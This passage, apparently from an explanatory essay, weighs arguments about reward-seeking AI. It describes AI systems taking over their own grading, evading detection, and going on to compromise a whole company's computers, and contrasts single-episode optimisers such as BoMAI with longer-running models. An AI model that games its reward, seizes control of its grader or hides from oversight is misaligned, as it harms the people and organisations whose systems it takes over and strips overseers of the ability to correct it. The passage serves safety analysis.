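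Christiano's argument and the retreat argument are both about an AI that wants reward, but their conclusions are opposite. Christiano thinks a much more capable system in the position of the Hugging Face agents could do damage that people might not recover from. Zvi agrees this is possible, because taking over the grading may be the best way to succeed at a hard enough task, and a system that needs to avoid being caught might go on to compromise the whole company. But he also lists several ways such an incident could end much better, including one in which the AI gets its reward and then has no further interest in the computers it controls.

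That outcome is most plausible for a model that, like BoMAI, optimizes only for reward within a single short episode, and much less plausible for one that expects to keep receiving reward for as long as it is in use. The o3 study can't show which kind a trained model would resemble, because none of its tests gave a model control of its own reward and then left it running.
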